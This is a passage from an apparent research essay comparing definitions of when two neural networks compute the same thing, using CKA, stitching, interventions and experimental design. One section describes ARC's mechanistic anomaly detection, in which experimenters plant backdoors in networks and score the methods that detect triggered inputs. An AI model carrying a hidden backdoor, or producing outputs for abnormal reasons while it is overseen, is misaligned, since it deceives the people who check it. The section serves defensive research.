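An imperfect behavioural criterion can be used to compare definitions of sameness, and a definition that does well may later expose faults in the criterion. The thermometer came to be trusted in a similar way. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first judged temperature by touch. The mercury thermometer agreed with touch well enough to be worth using, and then turned out to be more regular, for example in giving nearly the same melting point for different samples of one material. People eventually trusted it over touch. Likewise, psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with teachers' opinions,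 but by 1955 they would believe a score of 135 even if three teachers complained that the child was stupid.

In practice, many researchers have not been willing to do this much work. Schimmack finds in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid.

### How Regnault tested thermometers

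Thermometry also provides an example of a test that needs no outside criterion, which the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water but disagree in between. In the historical measurements reproduced in NYU's lecture notes on the book, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water one 26 when the mercury one reads 50. Finding out which liquid expands evenly with temperature seems to require a thermometer already known to be right.

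In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature of the mixture should be. Mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated values. They read 38.6 when the calculated value was 40 on a scale from 0 to 80, while alcohol thermometers read 33.7. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and John Dalton rejected that assumption.

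In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault used a less demanding test. A type of thermometer can be accurate only if thermometers of that type agree with one another, so he varied their construction and compared the readings. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury thermometers made from two kinds of glass read 360.5°C and 354°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, stresses that Regnault had shown only that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct.

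Researchers can test a definition of sameness by applying it to two networks, then changing something that is supposed to be irrelevant, such as drawing a new sample of the same kind of input. The definition should still give the same result. Ordinary CKA fails this test when layers are wide and inputs are few, because its score then depends heavily on the number of inputs. Researchers could discover this without agreeing on what sameness is.

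Passing Regnault's test is not enough, because thermometers that are all stuck at 20°C agree perfectly. A similarity measure that gave every pair of networks a score of 1 would be just as consistent. The test also could not decide between two types of thermometer that were each consistent but disagreed with each other. And it assumes that a body has only one temperature at a time. Chang calls this the principle of single value and holds that neither logic nor experience can justify it. The corresponding assumption for networks is more doubtful, since "computing the same thing" may refer to several different relations.

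### What a failed inference counts against

The third premise is the weakest. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can never refute a single hypothesis, only a group of them. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem in testing for a trait. When two tests that should correlate do not, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the trait.

Suppose two networks have a CKA of 0.95, but an edit that works in one fails in the other. The arrangement of activations may be the wrong thing to compare, but the threshold may also be too low, the layer badly chosen or the edit poorly designed. One failure is therefore weak evidence against the definition. It is stronger evidence if it persists when the experimenter changes the layer, the inputs and the threshold, and if a rival definition does better on the same pairs of networks.

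A rival definition must also permit some inferences. A definition that counts two networks as the same only when all their weights are identical never permits a bad inference, but it is almost never useful. A fair comparison has to count both kinds of error, calling networks the same when the inference fails and calling them different when it would have succeeded.

### Sensitivity and specificity

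Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested similarity measures against two criteria in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity).

They began with two intuitions about BERT, an early language model. Networks that differ only in their random seeds should count as similar, and a layer that has lost important components should count as different. They compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions accounting for more of a layer's activity. Projection-weighted CCA failed the first test because it put the seventh layers of two BERT networks further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer they compared it with in the same network.

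CKA failed the second test. The researchers deleted a layer's components, starting with the smallest, until the measured damage exceeded the difference between two seeds. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components. By then, a simple classifier that used the layer to judge whether film reviews were positive had fallen from 80% accuracy to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. With Procrustes distance, they had to delete about 85% of the components, which left accuracy at about 70%. With the weighted CCA, they had to delete about 55%, which left accuracy at about 75%.

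Ding and colleagues then replaced the intuitions with measured outcomes:

1. Collect representations that vary in some respect, such as seed or depth.
2. Measure an outcome for each, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on it.
3. Take the representation with the best outcome as the reference.
4. For every other representation, record its distance from the reference and the difference in outcome.
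5. Calculate the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if they put the representations in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The table gives the main results for language models. In the first two rows the outcome is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the layer. In the others it is the accuracy of the whole network on sentences unlike those it was trained on.

| What varied | Outcome | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
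|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | Judging film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

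Procrustes distance ranked first or second in every row, although CKA and CCA were far more popular. No measure did well in the last two rows.

The third row also corrected the intuition that a measure's sensitivity to the seed is a fault, because some of that sensitivity reflected real differences in behaviour. The 100 networks behind that row differed only in the seed for fine-tuning, the last stage of training, yet their accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures detected some of this difference from ordinary sentences alone. Cronbach and Meehl describe this kind of correction, in which researchers use better evidence to overrule the criterion they started with.

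The method assumes that a difference in accuracy is a good proxy for a difference in function. Two networks that each get 70% of the questions right count as alike even if they fail on different questions. A classifier's accuracy also depends on how much information it can extract from a layer, which may be more than the network uses. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, a later study, removed parts of networks and found that every measure it tested was more sensitive to what a linear classifier could extract than to the network's own performance.

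### Small Transformers that match brackets

*Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) uses a task with a known solution. The networks read strings made of 20 types of bracket and had to predict which closing bracket could come next. After "([]", for example, the only valid closing bracket is ")". A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing each position's nesting depth and then looking back for the latest unmatched bracket at the current depth. The trained networks seemed to do roughly this.

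The networks came in five widths, from 16 to 256 units, with three seeds for each, and were trained on strings nested at most 10 deep. All of them became almost perfect on new bracket patterns within that depth, but their performance varied on deeper ones. To compare networks of equal width, Friedman and colleagues computed CKA on the vectors that the second layer uses to find the matching bracket. They also counted how often two networks predicted the same closing bracket.

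CKA rose with width, but the networks' predictions agreed less on strings unlike the training data. Higher CKA therefore did not mean that the wide networks handled unfamiliar strings more alike.

The failure could be due to CKA or to the choice of layer. Friedman and colleagues had picked those vectors because the known algorithm depends on them. When they tried other parts of the network, CKA followed the agreement in predictions more closely on the output of the second layer's feedforward block, which processes each position separately. So the failure may count more against one way of comparing arrangements than against comparing them in general. Three seeds also give only three pairs of networks per width. The criterion is agreement on the top prediction, which ignores differences in confidence.

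### The ReSi benchmark

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of test to 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). They used two sources of ground truth.

Grounding by prediction tests a similarity measure against the networks' outputs. Ten networks differ only in their seeds, and the measure does well if pairs whose representations get lower similarity scores also differ more in accuracy or in their individual answers. This assumes that differences in outputs come from the representations, but they may come from the final classifier, which turns the last layer into an answer.

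Grounding by design checks a similarity measure against known facts about how the networks were made. In one test, some groups of networks learn from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones. In another, the training data contain an artificial clue to the label, which is more reliable for some groups than for others. In a third, researchers alter the training examples more for some groups than for others. In these three tests, the measure should score networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. In a final test, it should score layers that are close together in one network as more similar than layers that are far apart.

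The design tests rest on the assumption that different training produces different representations. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues checked that the networks behaved as intended, but concede that two networks with identical behaviour could still differ internally. The test on layers could also give a correct measure a low score if one layer transformed the activations and the next undid the change.

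No measure was best throughout. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a little-used measure that compares each input's nearest neighbours, ranked first for images. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half.

Results also varied within a single test. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the groups, CKA scored 1.00 at detecting the artificial clue in an image network but only 0.38 in BERT, where no measure scored above 0.64. Among ten BERT networks that differed only by seed, 15 of the 24 measures correlated negatively with differences in accuracy, so any relationship was in the wrong direction.

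The 24 measures and the ones that Ding and Friedman and their colleagues tested all work from recorded activations, so the experiments compare versions of the first view. They show how to test a definition against an outside outcome, but none tests the first view against interchange interventions or a shared algorithm.

### Different purposes, different definitions

Pluralists hold that a definition of sameness can be better or worse for a given purpose, but that none is best overall. Results such as ReSi's support this view. Similarity measures have not converged in the way that thermometers working on different principles eventually did. In the nineteenth century, for example, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers, and they all gave about −40°C.

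Pluralism also has a precedent in Carnap's work on confirmation. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis when the hypothesis is probably true given the evidence, but also when the evidence makes it more probable than before. Neither relation implies the other. A hypothesis can still be probable after evidence lowers its probability from 0.95 to 0.90, and still be improbable after evidence raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.10. Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced this absurd result to mixing the two relations, which shows that insisting on a single definition can lead to errors.

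The two networks for $x_1^2 x_2^2$ show even more directly that no single yes-or-no definition can serve every purpose. Someone looking for hidden triggers should treat the networks as the same, because checking one is as good as checking the other, but someone planning to edit their inner steps should treat them as different.

Pluralists are right about this, but it doesn't follow that all definitions are equally good. A given purpose usually has several candidate definitions, and experiments can compare them. It is also unclear in advance how many purposes one definition can serve. For example, Cronbach and Meehl describe a personality scale that psychologists derived from patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Professional actors also scored high on it, as did hunters who had carelessly shot someone. Clinicians who knew the scale would have expected this, although it is hard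 to think of a simple description that covers both groups.

### Whether an output arises for the normal reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has described a task that requires a definition of "the same internal computation", but nobody yet has a satisfactory one. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an AI that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In all the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. On a new input, the AI again predicts a picture of the diamond, but this time a thief will have replaced it with a fake. ARC wants to detect that the prediction no longer arises for the normal reason.

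The definition is needed here to tell whether one network computes the same thing on two inputs. That purpose rules out some candidate definitions. Comparing outputs is useless, because the predicted picture is the same in both cases. Looking for unusual inputs isn't enough either, because, as ARC points out, a network may process a strange input normally and an ordinary-looking one abnormally.

ARC admits that it does not have an adequate notion of explanation and is looking for one. Erik Jenner, who proposes a more experimental approach, notes that anomalous mechanisms also have no generally accepted formal definition, and says that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

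Both nevertheless describe experiments that could compare candidates now. An experimenter can train a network to do a task and also plant a backdoor in it. A detection method is given examples of normal inputs and has to classify whether a new input has set off the backdoor. Because the experimenter planted the backdoor, they can count the triggers each method misses and the normal inputs it wrongly flags. Possible methods include ARC's attempt to formalise explanations and others based on causal abstraction. ARC also suggests using mechanisms that language models already have. For example, a model may give a character in a story a wrong answer because the model lacks the information, or because it is portraying a character who wouldn't know the answer.

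Jenner accepts that such tests may be poor proxies for the cases that matter, because the network learned its backdoor during training. The main worry is an AI that misbehaves in a situation that never came up in training.

In other cases, the right verdict is unclear. A discussion below Jenner's post considers a string of text that makes a language model answer "170" to any sum. If the sum is 78 + 92, 170 is correct, and the model may have worked it out, answered 170 because of the string, or done some of both. The same answer to 12 + 5 is plainly abnormal. Whatever the right verdict on 78 + 92, a method that can't flag even the 12 + 5 case is a poor candidate.

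## Designing an experiment on which the definitions disagree

If two definitions give the same verdict on every pair of networks in an experiment, no result can favour one over the other. The experiment needs separating pairs, which are pairs of networks that one definition calls the same and another calls different. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the purpose. Name the conclusion that someone wants to draw from a verdict of "same", for example that a change to one network will have the same effect in the other.
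2. Write each definition as a full operationalisation, with its layer, inputs, permitted maps and threshold.
3. Find separating pairs.
4. Choose an external criterion, an outcome that none of the definitions specifies, because a definition always passes its own test.
5. Tabulate what each definition predicts about the criterion for each pair.
6. Write down what each possible result will change.
7. Add controls that would expose a success due to something other than a shared computation.

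Researchers should complete all seven steps on paper before they measure the criterion. Otherwise they can rescue almost any definition by moving its threshold.

*Toward 'Computational-Rationality' Approaches to Arbitrating Models of Cognition* shows the value of working out predictions before running an experiment. This psychology paper compares four models of how confident people are in their perceptual judgements. The researchers simulated all four, found the conditions where the predictions diverged most, and tested people only under those conditions. The results revealed differences between two models that had seemed to explain the data equally well.

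### Three pairs of linear networks

Three pairs of small networks are enough to separate the three views. Each network has two linear hidden units, and its output is a weighted sum of them. The inputs are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Pair | Hidden layers | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Idle unit | $(x_1, 0)$ and $(x_1, 3x_2)$ | $x_1$ in both |
| Loud unit | $(10x_2, x_1)$ and $(10x_2, x_3)$ | $x_1$ and $x_3$ |
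| Sum | $(a+b, c)$ and $(a, b+c)$ | $a+b+c$ in both |

Each view needs a measurable criterion. For the first view, two networks count as the same if their linear CKA is at least 0.9. For the second, they count as the same if a linear map can stitch each network's hidden layer into the other without changing the receiving network's output. For the third, the experimenter names a hidden variable, and both networks must respond to interchange interventions on it as the algorithm predicts. The variable is $x_1$ for the idle-unit and loud-unit pairs and $a+b$ for the sum pair.

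The CKA scores, in the order of the table, are

$$\frac{1^2}{\sqrt{1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+9^2}} \approx 0.11,\qquad \frac{100^2}{100^2+1^2} \approx 0.9999,\qquad \frac{1^2+1^2+1^2}{\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+2^2}} = 0.6 .$$

The idle-unit networks compute the same function, but their CKA is low because one of them has a strong unit that doesn't affect its output. Both loud-unit networks contain the same strong unit, which affects neither output, so their CKA is nearly perfect even though they compute unrelated functions.

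Stitching gives the opposite results on these two pairs. A linear map can carry $x_1$ between the idle-unit networks in either direction. No map can obtain $x_3$ from $x_1$ and $x_2$, so stitching fails for the loud-unit pair. For the sum pair, stitching succeeds without any translation, because the output is still $a+b+c$ when $a+b$ replaces the other network's $a$ and $c$ replaces its $b+c$.

The loud-unit pair also shows why an operationalisation has to specify which output counts as correct. Grant describes a form of stitching that trains the map to make the receiving network reproduce the source network's behaviour. Such a map can put $x_1$ where the receiving network keeps $x_3$, so the receiving network outputs $x_1$ and the stitch succeeds perfectly, even though the two networks compute unrelated functions. Grant cites work by Smith and colleagues that stitched together networks trained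 on notably different tasks.

The sum pair separates stitching from interventions. With the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 6, 9) from the earlier digit-adding example, swapping $a+b$ should change the output to 13. The network with a unit for $a+b$ does output 13. In the other network, whose units hold $a$ and $b+c$, swapping either unit or both gives a different answer. Swapping a mixture of the two units also fails, because $a$ and $b+c$ do not determine $a+b$.

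A probe could miss this. The best linear estimate of $a+b$ from the second network's units is $a + (b+c)/2$, which explains 75% of the variance of $a+b$. Someone who accepted any probe that explains more than 70% of the variance would wrongly conclude that some part of the network carries $a+b$.

### The best definition depends on the criterion

The table compares the verdicts with two possible criteria: whether the networks' outputs agree, and whether an edit to the named variable in one network has a counterpart in the other.

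| Pair | CKA | Stitching | Interventions | Outputs agree | Edit carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle unit | different | same | same | yes | yes |
| Loud unit | same | different | different | no | no |
| Sum | different | same | different | yes | no |

If the criterion is agreement of outputs, stitching gives the correct verdict on all three pairs, interventions on two and CKA on none. If the criterion is the edit, interventions are correct on all three, stitching on two and CKA on one. The definition that does best therefore depends on the criterion, even though the networks and the verdicts are the same.

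Neither result is strong evidence for the view it favors. An interchange intervention edits a hidden variable, so the edit criterion is very close to the third view's own test. Agreement of outputs is similarly close to the second view, one form of which defines sameness as computing the same function.

A criterion less similar to both tests gives a different ranking of the definitions. Suppose the purpose is to retrain only the output weights for new tasks, and the criterion is whether both hidden layers support the same new tasks. None of the three pairs meets this criterion. For example, the network with the layer $(x_1, 3x_2)$ can learn to output $x_2$, but its partner cannot. The network with $(a+b, c)$ can learn to output $c$ perfectly, but its partner can account for only half of the variance of $c$. By this criterion, CKA and interventions each give the correct answer for two pairs,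 and stitching does for one.

No threshold can make CKA predict agreement of outputs, because it would have to accept the idle-unit pair at 0.11 and reject the loud-unit pair at 0.9999. Another measure of arrangement might do better. With the silent unit dropped from the layer $(x_1, 0)$, CCA scores the three pairs 1, 0.5 and 0.625, and a threshold of 0.6 correctly predicts agreement of outputs for all three. But adding faint unrelated noise to the silent unit lowers the idle-unit score to 0.5, the same as the loud-unit score, so no threshold can then separate those two pairs.

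### Building pairs and searching for them

Constructing networks algebraically, as in the three linear pairs, gives exact scores and leaves no doubt about what each network does. However, nobody trains such networks for practical use, so this method can prove that two definitions disagree somewhere, but not that they disagree often.

Compiling known programs into networks gives somewhat more realistic pairs. For example, Sun and Toneva built permutation detectors whose outputs nearly match but whose steps differ by design.

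A third source is optimisation, which searches for disagreement automatically. Wang and Simoncelli (2008) developed this method in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* to compare models of human perception. The experimenter holds one model's score fixed, makes the other model's score as high and as low as possible, and then swaps the models' roles.

The simplest example is the contrast between a bright square and a darker background. One model computes perceived contrast as the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the brightness of the background. Suppose the screen can show brightnesses from 10 to 100, and the search starts with a background of 20 and a square of 40.

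| Held fixed | One extreme | Other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Difference = 20 | (10, 30), ratio 2 | (80, 100), ratio 0.25 |
| Ratio = 1 | (10, 20), difference 10 | (50, 100), difference 50 |

People then say which image in each row has the higher contrast. If they easily tell (10, 30) from (80, 100), the difference model is wrong, because it gives both images the same contrast. If they also tell (10, 20) from (50, 100), both models are wrong. The method can therefore show that a model is wrong, but it can't fully validate a model that passes.

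Wang and Simoncelli also applied the method to two measures of image quality. Mean squared error averages the squared changes to the pixels, while the structural similarity index compares local patterns. Five people judged 200 pairs of synthesised images. At medium and high levels of distortion, pairs with equal mean squared error were much easier to tell apart than pairs with equal structural similarity, which favoured the structural index. The search follows the slope of the score and can get stuck before it reaches the true extreme, so a pair that people can't tell apart may be weak evidence. If people can tell a pair apart, that still counts fully against the model whose score was held fixed.

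To compare definitions of sameness, one replaces the images with pairs of networks and the human judges with the external criterion. The idle-unit pair is one point on such a search. For the layers $(x_1, 0)$ and $(x_1, kx_2)$, both with output $x_1$, stitching succeeds at every value of $k$, while

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^4}}$$

falls from 1 at $k=0$ to 0.71 at $k=1$, 0.11 at $k=3$ and 0.01 at $k=10$. If the criterion changes along the way, stitching has missed something relevant. If it stays the same, CKA has responded to something irrelevant. The loud-unit pair comes from a similar search with stitching held at failure. For the layers $(kx_2, x_1)$ and $(kx_2, x_3)$, CKA is $k^4/(k^4+1)$, which rises from 0 at $k=0$ to 0.9999 at $k=10$.

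### Controversial stimuli and optimised scores

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, look for inputs on which two models confidently disagree. For two image classifiers $A$ and $B$, a simple version of their score for an image $x$ is

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7 \mid x),\; p_B(3 \mid x)\,\},$$

where $p_A(7 \mid x)$ is the probability that $A$ gives to the image showing a 7. If $A$ gives 0.9 to a 7 and $B$ gives 0.8 to a 3, the score is 0.8. Using the minimum ensures that a high score requires both models to be confident. A computer starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score. Whatever people then see in the image, they cannot agree with both models, so their answers are evidence against at least one.

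Golan and colleagues compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits by showing 30 people 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary test images. The images designed to make two conventional classifiers disagree mostly looked meaningless to people, which counted against both classifiers. Over the whole set, a model that classifies an image by how well it can generate that image as each digit predicted people's answers best. But the conventional classifiers were better at predicting answers to the ordinary digits, and no model accounted for all the explainable variation in people's answers.

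A definition that does better than others on pairs of networks built to make the definitions disagree may do worse on pairs that arise from ordinary training, so an experiment should report results for both. To find less artificial pairs, researchers could compute several similarity scores between thousands of trained networks and keep only the pairs on which the scores conflict. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) uses a similar approach to compare classifiers. Instead of synthesising images, it searches a large unlabelled collection for those on which the classifiers disagree most.

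Golan and colleagues also rescaled the models' confidence before comparing them. Scores from different definitions of sameness need similar rescaling, because a CKA of 0.8 and a stitching accuracy of 0.8 do not represent the same degree of similarity.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* directly optimises similarity measures. The researchers started with random noise and adjusted it until its measured similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains was nearly perfect. During the optimisation, they tested whether a simple classifier could read task information from the altered noise, such as whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion.

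No similarity score had the same meaning across all measures and datasets. In one dataset, most of the task information became readable at scores ranging from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 could be enough for that dataset, while another dataset needed more than 0.8. In the second dataset, even a CKA near 1 did not guarantee that the classifier could read the information as well as it could from the real recordings.

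The researchers then optimised two scores together to find which combinations were possible. For the dataset they show, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse, so experimenters need not look for pairs with high Procrustes and low CKA. However, the results partly depend on how the optimiser works. The method also produces only matrices of activations, so it cannot test definitions based on stitching or interventions, which need later layers to act on those activations. Testing those definitions would require optimising the weights of a network instead.

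### Untrained networks and equal maps

An untrained network makes a useful control because it has not learned the computation in question. Suppose an untrained network's hidden layer is $(0.3x_1 + 0.8x_2,\; -0.5x_1 + 0.4x_2)$. A linear map recovers $x_1$ exactly by taking 0.4 times the first unit minus 0.8 times the second and dividing by 0.52. Stitching this layer into the network whose hidden layer is $(x_1, 0)$ therefore works perfectly. If a trained network did equally well, its success would not be evidence that training had made the two networks similar.

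Alignment maps also need equal capacity to fit the data. If stitching may use any linear map while the intervention test may use only rotations, more pairs may count as the same under stitching simply because its maps are more flexible. For layers of 768 units, a general linear map has 589,824 adjustable numbers, and a rotation has only 294,528. As a further check, experimenters can train the same kind of map after shuffling which source activations go with which target inputs, since any success that remains cannot come from a correspondence between the networks.

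Experimenters also need a pair of networks that should pass the test, such as a network and a copy of it with its units reordered. If that pair fails, the test is faulty.

### Expected information gain

Researchers can choose the experiment that will probably provide the most information. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) introduced a measure of this, based on Claude Shannon's information theory. *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (Box and Hill, 1967) describes a procedure for choosing between rival mechanisms. After each experiment, the procedure calculates which conditions would best separate the rivals in the next one.

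Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty that an experiment will bring, in bits. For hypotheses $m$ and possible outcomes $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{EIG} = \sum_m \sum_y p(m)\,p(y \mid m)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid m)}{p(y)} .$$

Here $p(m)$ is the probability of a hypothesis before the experiment, $p(y \mid m)$ is the probability it gives to an outcome, and $p(y)$ is the average of those probabilities over the hypotheses. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that this formula is also the mutual information between the hypothesis and the outcome.

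Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and the experiment either succeeds or fails. Let $h(p)$ be the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability $p$. If one hypothesis predicts success with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, then

$$\mathrm{EIG} = h(0.5) - \tfrac12\big[h(0.9) + h(0.1)\big] = 1 - 0.469 \approx 0.53 .$$

If they predict 0.9 and 0.85, then

$$\mathrm{EIG} = h(0.875) - \tfrac12\big[h(0.9) + h(0.85)\big] = 0.5436 - 0.5394 \approx 0.004 .$$

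A success raises the probability of the favoured hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9 in the 0.9 and 0.1 case, but only to 0.514 in the 0.9 and 0.85 case. Matching the expected information from one trial of the stronger experiment would take at least about 130 independent trials of the weaker one.

*Optimal Bayesian Design for Model Discrimination via Classification* (Hainy, Price and colleagues, 2018) discusses the chance of choosing the wrong hypothesis after seeing the result, an alternative that is easier to interpret. This chance is 10% for the 0.9 and 0.1 experiment and 47.5% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

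These calculations are worth doing even when a design looks obviously good. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* cites a study in which Balietti and colleagues asked experts to choose two settings of an economics game so that rival models would make different predictions. The experts' design cost more and gave less information than one found by computer.

### What a probability on a definition means

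Hainy and colleagues assume that one of the candidate models is true, but definitions are not true or false, so their probabilities need another meaning. Here, giving the third view a probability of 0.7 means being 70% confident that its verdicts predict the external criterion better than the other candidates' verdicts do, over the kinds of network that matter for the purpose. This is a claim about networks that more experiments can settle. The probability may change if the criterion or the kind of network does.

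A sensible set of hypotheses includes the possibility that none of the definitions predicts the criterion. Otherwise, the definitions' probabilities must add up to 1, and the least bad definition can look well supported.

The calculation also shows that a control can almost double an experiment's expected information gain. Suppose the predictions are again 0.9 and 0.1, but there is an even chance that the editing method is broken, which would make the success rate 0.1 whichever definition is better. The overall predictions become 0.5 and 0.1, and the expected gain falls from 0.53 to 0.15 bits. If the experimenter first tries the method on a pair that should pass and learns whether it works, the expected gain is half of 0.53, or 0.27 bits.

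All these figures depend on the predicted success rates. Rainforth and colleagues say that the method works only as well as its model of the experiment, and that a simpler rule of thumb can be better when nobody can build an accurate model. Golan and colleagues selected images by their disagreement score because they judged expected information gain too difficult to use with complex vision models without strong assumptions. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes both expected reduction in uncertainty and maximum differentiation as ways to choose stimuli for comparing models.

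### A design for two language models

Suppose a team retrains one language model to predict how another will respond to the same retraining. The team expects the side effects to match if both models compute a task in the same way. The following design tests which definition of sameness best predicts whether the side effects match.

The models are GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Both are old and tiny by current standards, but their weights are public, each has 12 layers of width 768, and earlier studies found that they use different mechanisms for the sentences about John and Mary. The team starts with about 60 simple tasks that both models do well, such as completing those sentences, matching a verb to its subject, closing a bracket or continuing a repeated sequence. Each task has 2,000 prompts, which use only words that are a single token in both models so that positions line up.

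All three definitions use the activations after layer 8:

- For CKA, the team computes the debiased version at the last position of each prompt.
- For stitching, it trains a rotation with one scale factor on 1,500 prompts and replaces the activations at every position. The score is the share of the other 500 prompts on which the receiving model keeps its usual answer, in whichever direction is worse.
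- For interventions, it names one intermediate variable per task and looks for 64 directions in each model that carry it, again using a rotation. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy on new prompts in whichever model is worse.

Rotation and overall scaling don't change linear CKA, so all three definitions ignore the same linear differences. Transfers of this kind are also feasible in larger models, and Grant used them to compare versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to be toxic or nontoxic.

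In the John and Mary task, the variable is whether the first or the second name appears twice. In the base prompt, John gives the drink, so the answer is Mary. The source prompt uses the names Tom and Anna, and Anna gives the drink, so the answer is Tom. If the swap transfers only the position of the repeated name, the model's answer to the base prompt changes to John, which is the only result the team counts as a success. The answer changes to Tom if the swap transfers the finished answer instead.

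Each of the three definitions needs a threshold for counting two computations as the same. The team sets each threshold midway between the score for two Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds and the score for a trained model paired with an untrained one. It fixes the thresholds before any retraining.

The external criterion is how retraining changes the models' answers. For each task, the team writes 100 examples that follow a new rule, such as naming the giver instead of the receiver, and trains both models on them until each gets 95% right. It then tests both models on 400 related prompts not used in retraining, including sentences with three names and direct questions about who received the drink, and records whether each model's answer to each prompt has changed.

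The models agree on a prompt if both answers changed or neither did. Two models that each changed half their answers at random would agree half the time, so the team uses a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when perfect. The team repeats the retraining with five different orders of the examples and calculates how well each model agrees with itself across orders. It counts the side effects as carrying over if agreement between the models is at least 80% of agreement within them. If agreement within the models is 0.8, agreement between them must be at least 0.64. As a further control, the team retrains the models on examples with the old rule, since any changes this causes are not due to the new rule.

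The team first computes the verdicts for all 60 tasks, which requires no retraining on the new rules, and then chooses 30 of the tasks. In 24 of these, one definition disagrees with the other two, and each definition is the one that disagrees in eight tasks. In the other six, all three agree. The table gives the assumed probability under each hypothesis that the side effects carry over. Reversing the verdicts in a row swaps 0.8 and 0.2.

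| Verdicts of CKA, stitching and interventions | CKA predicts best | Stitching predicts best | Interventions predict best | None predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same, different, different | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| different, same, different | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| different, different, same | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| same, same, same | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If all four hypotheses start out equally likely, a task that splits the definitions is expected to give 0.19 bits of information. A task on which they agree is expected to give 0.06 bits, all about whether any of them predicts the criterion. If the search finds no tasks for one kind of split, the other two kinds can still separate all three definitions.

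Any two definitions disagree on 16 tasks. If the better of the two is right 80% of the time, there is less than a 1% chance that the other does as well or better on those tasks. If it is right only 65% of the time, the chance is about 16%, and the team would need more tasks. These figures treat the tasks as independent, but tasks in the same two models probably aren't, so the real chances of error are higher. After the first ten tasks, the team can replace the 80% figure with a better estimate and choose the remaining tasks accordingly, as in Box and Hill's procedure.

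Before starting, the team writes down what it will do with each result. It will adopt a definition only if the odds favor it by at least 9 to 1 over each alternative. Under the table's assumptions, each task that only one of two definitions predicts correctly multiplies the odds in that definition's favor by 4, so a definition needs at least two more correct predictions than each rival. It also needs at least 22 correct predictions out of 30 to reach 9 to 1 against the hypothesis that no definition predicts the results.

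If CKA wins, the team will use it to screen other models, because it needs only recorded activations. If interventions win, the team will do the extra work of naming and locating a variable for each task. If stitching and interventions both score well but neither leads by enough, the team will use stitching, which doesn't require an algorithm. Any winner must also pass the same test on GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M before the team uses it on larger models. If no definition reaches 22, the team will retrain every model it cares about and measure the side effects directly.

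## Does information that a network never uses count?

A layer can hold information that has no effect on the network's output. In the idle-unit pair from the previous section, both networks output $x_1$, but one also has a hidden unit with activation $3x_2$ and an outgoing weight of zero. These networks are different under the first view, where everything in the layer counts, but the same under the second, where only what affects the output counts.

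If unused information varies freely between networks that behave identically, and predicts nothing else of interest, people who think it counts should reconsider. People who think it doesn't count should reconsider if it predicts how two networks with the same function later differ in behavior, either on new inputs or after retraining.

### How hidden activity can change while the function stays fixed

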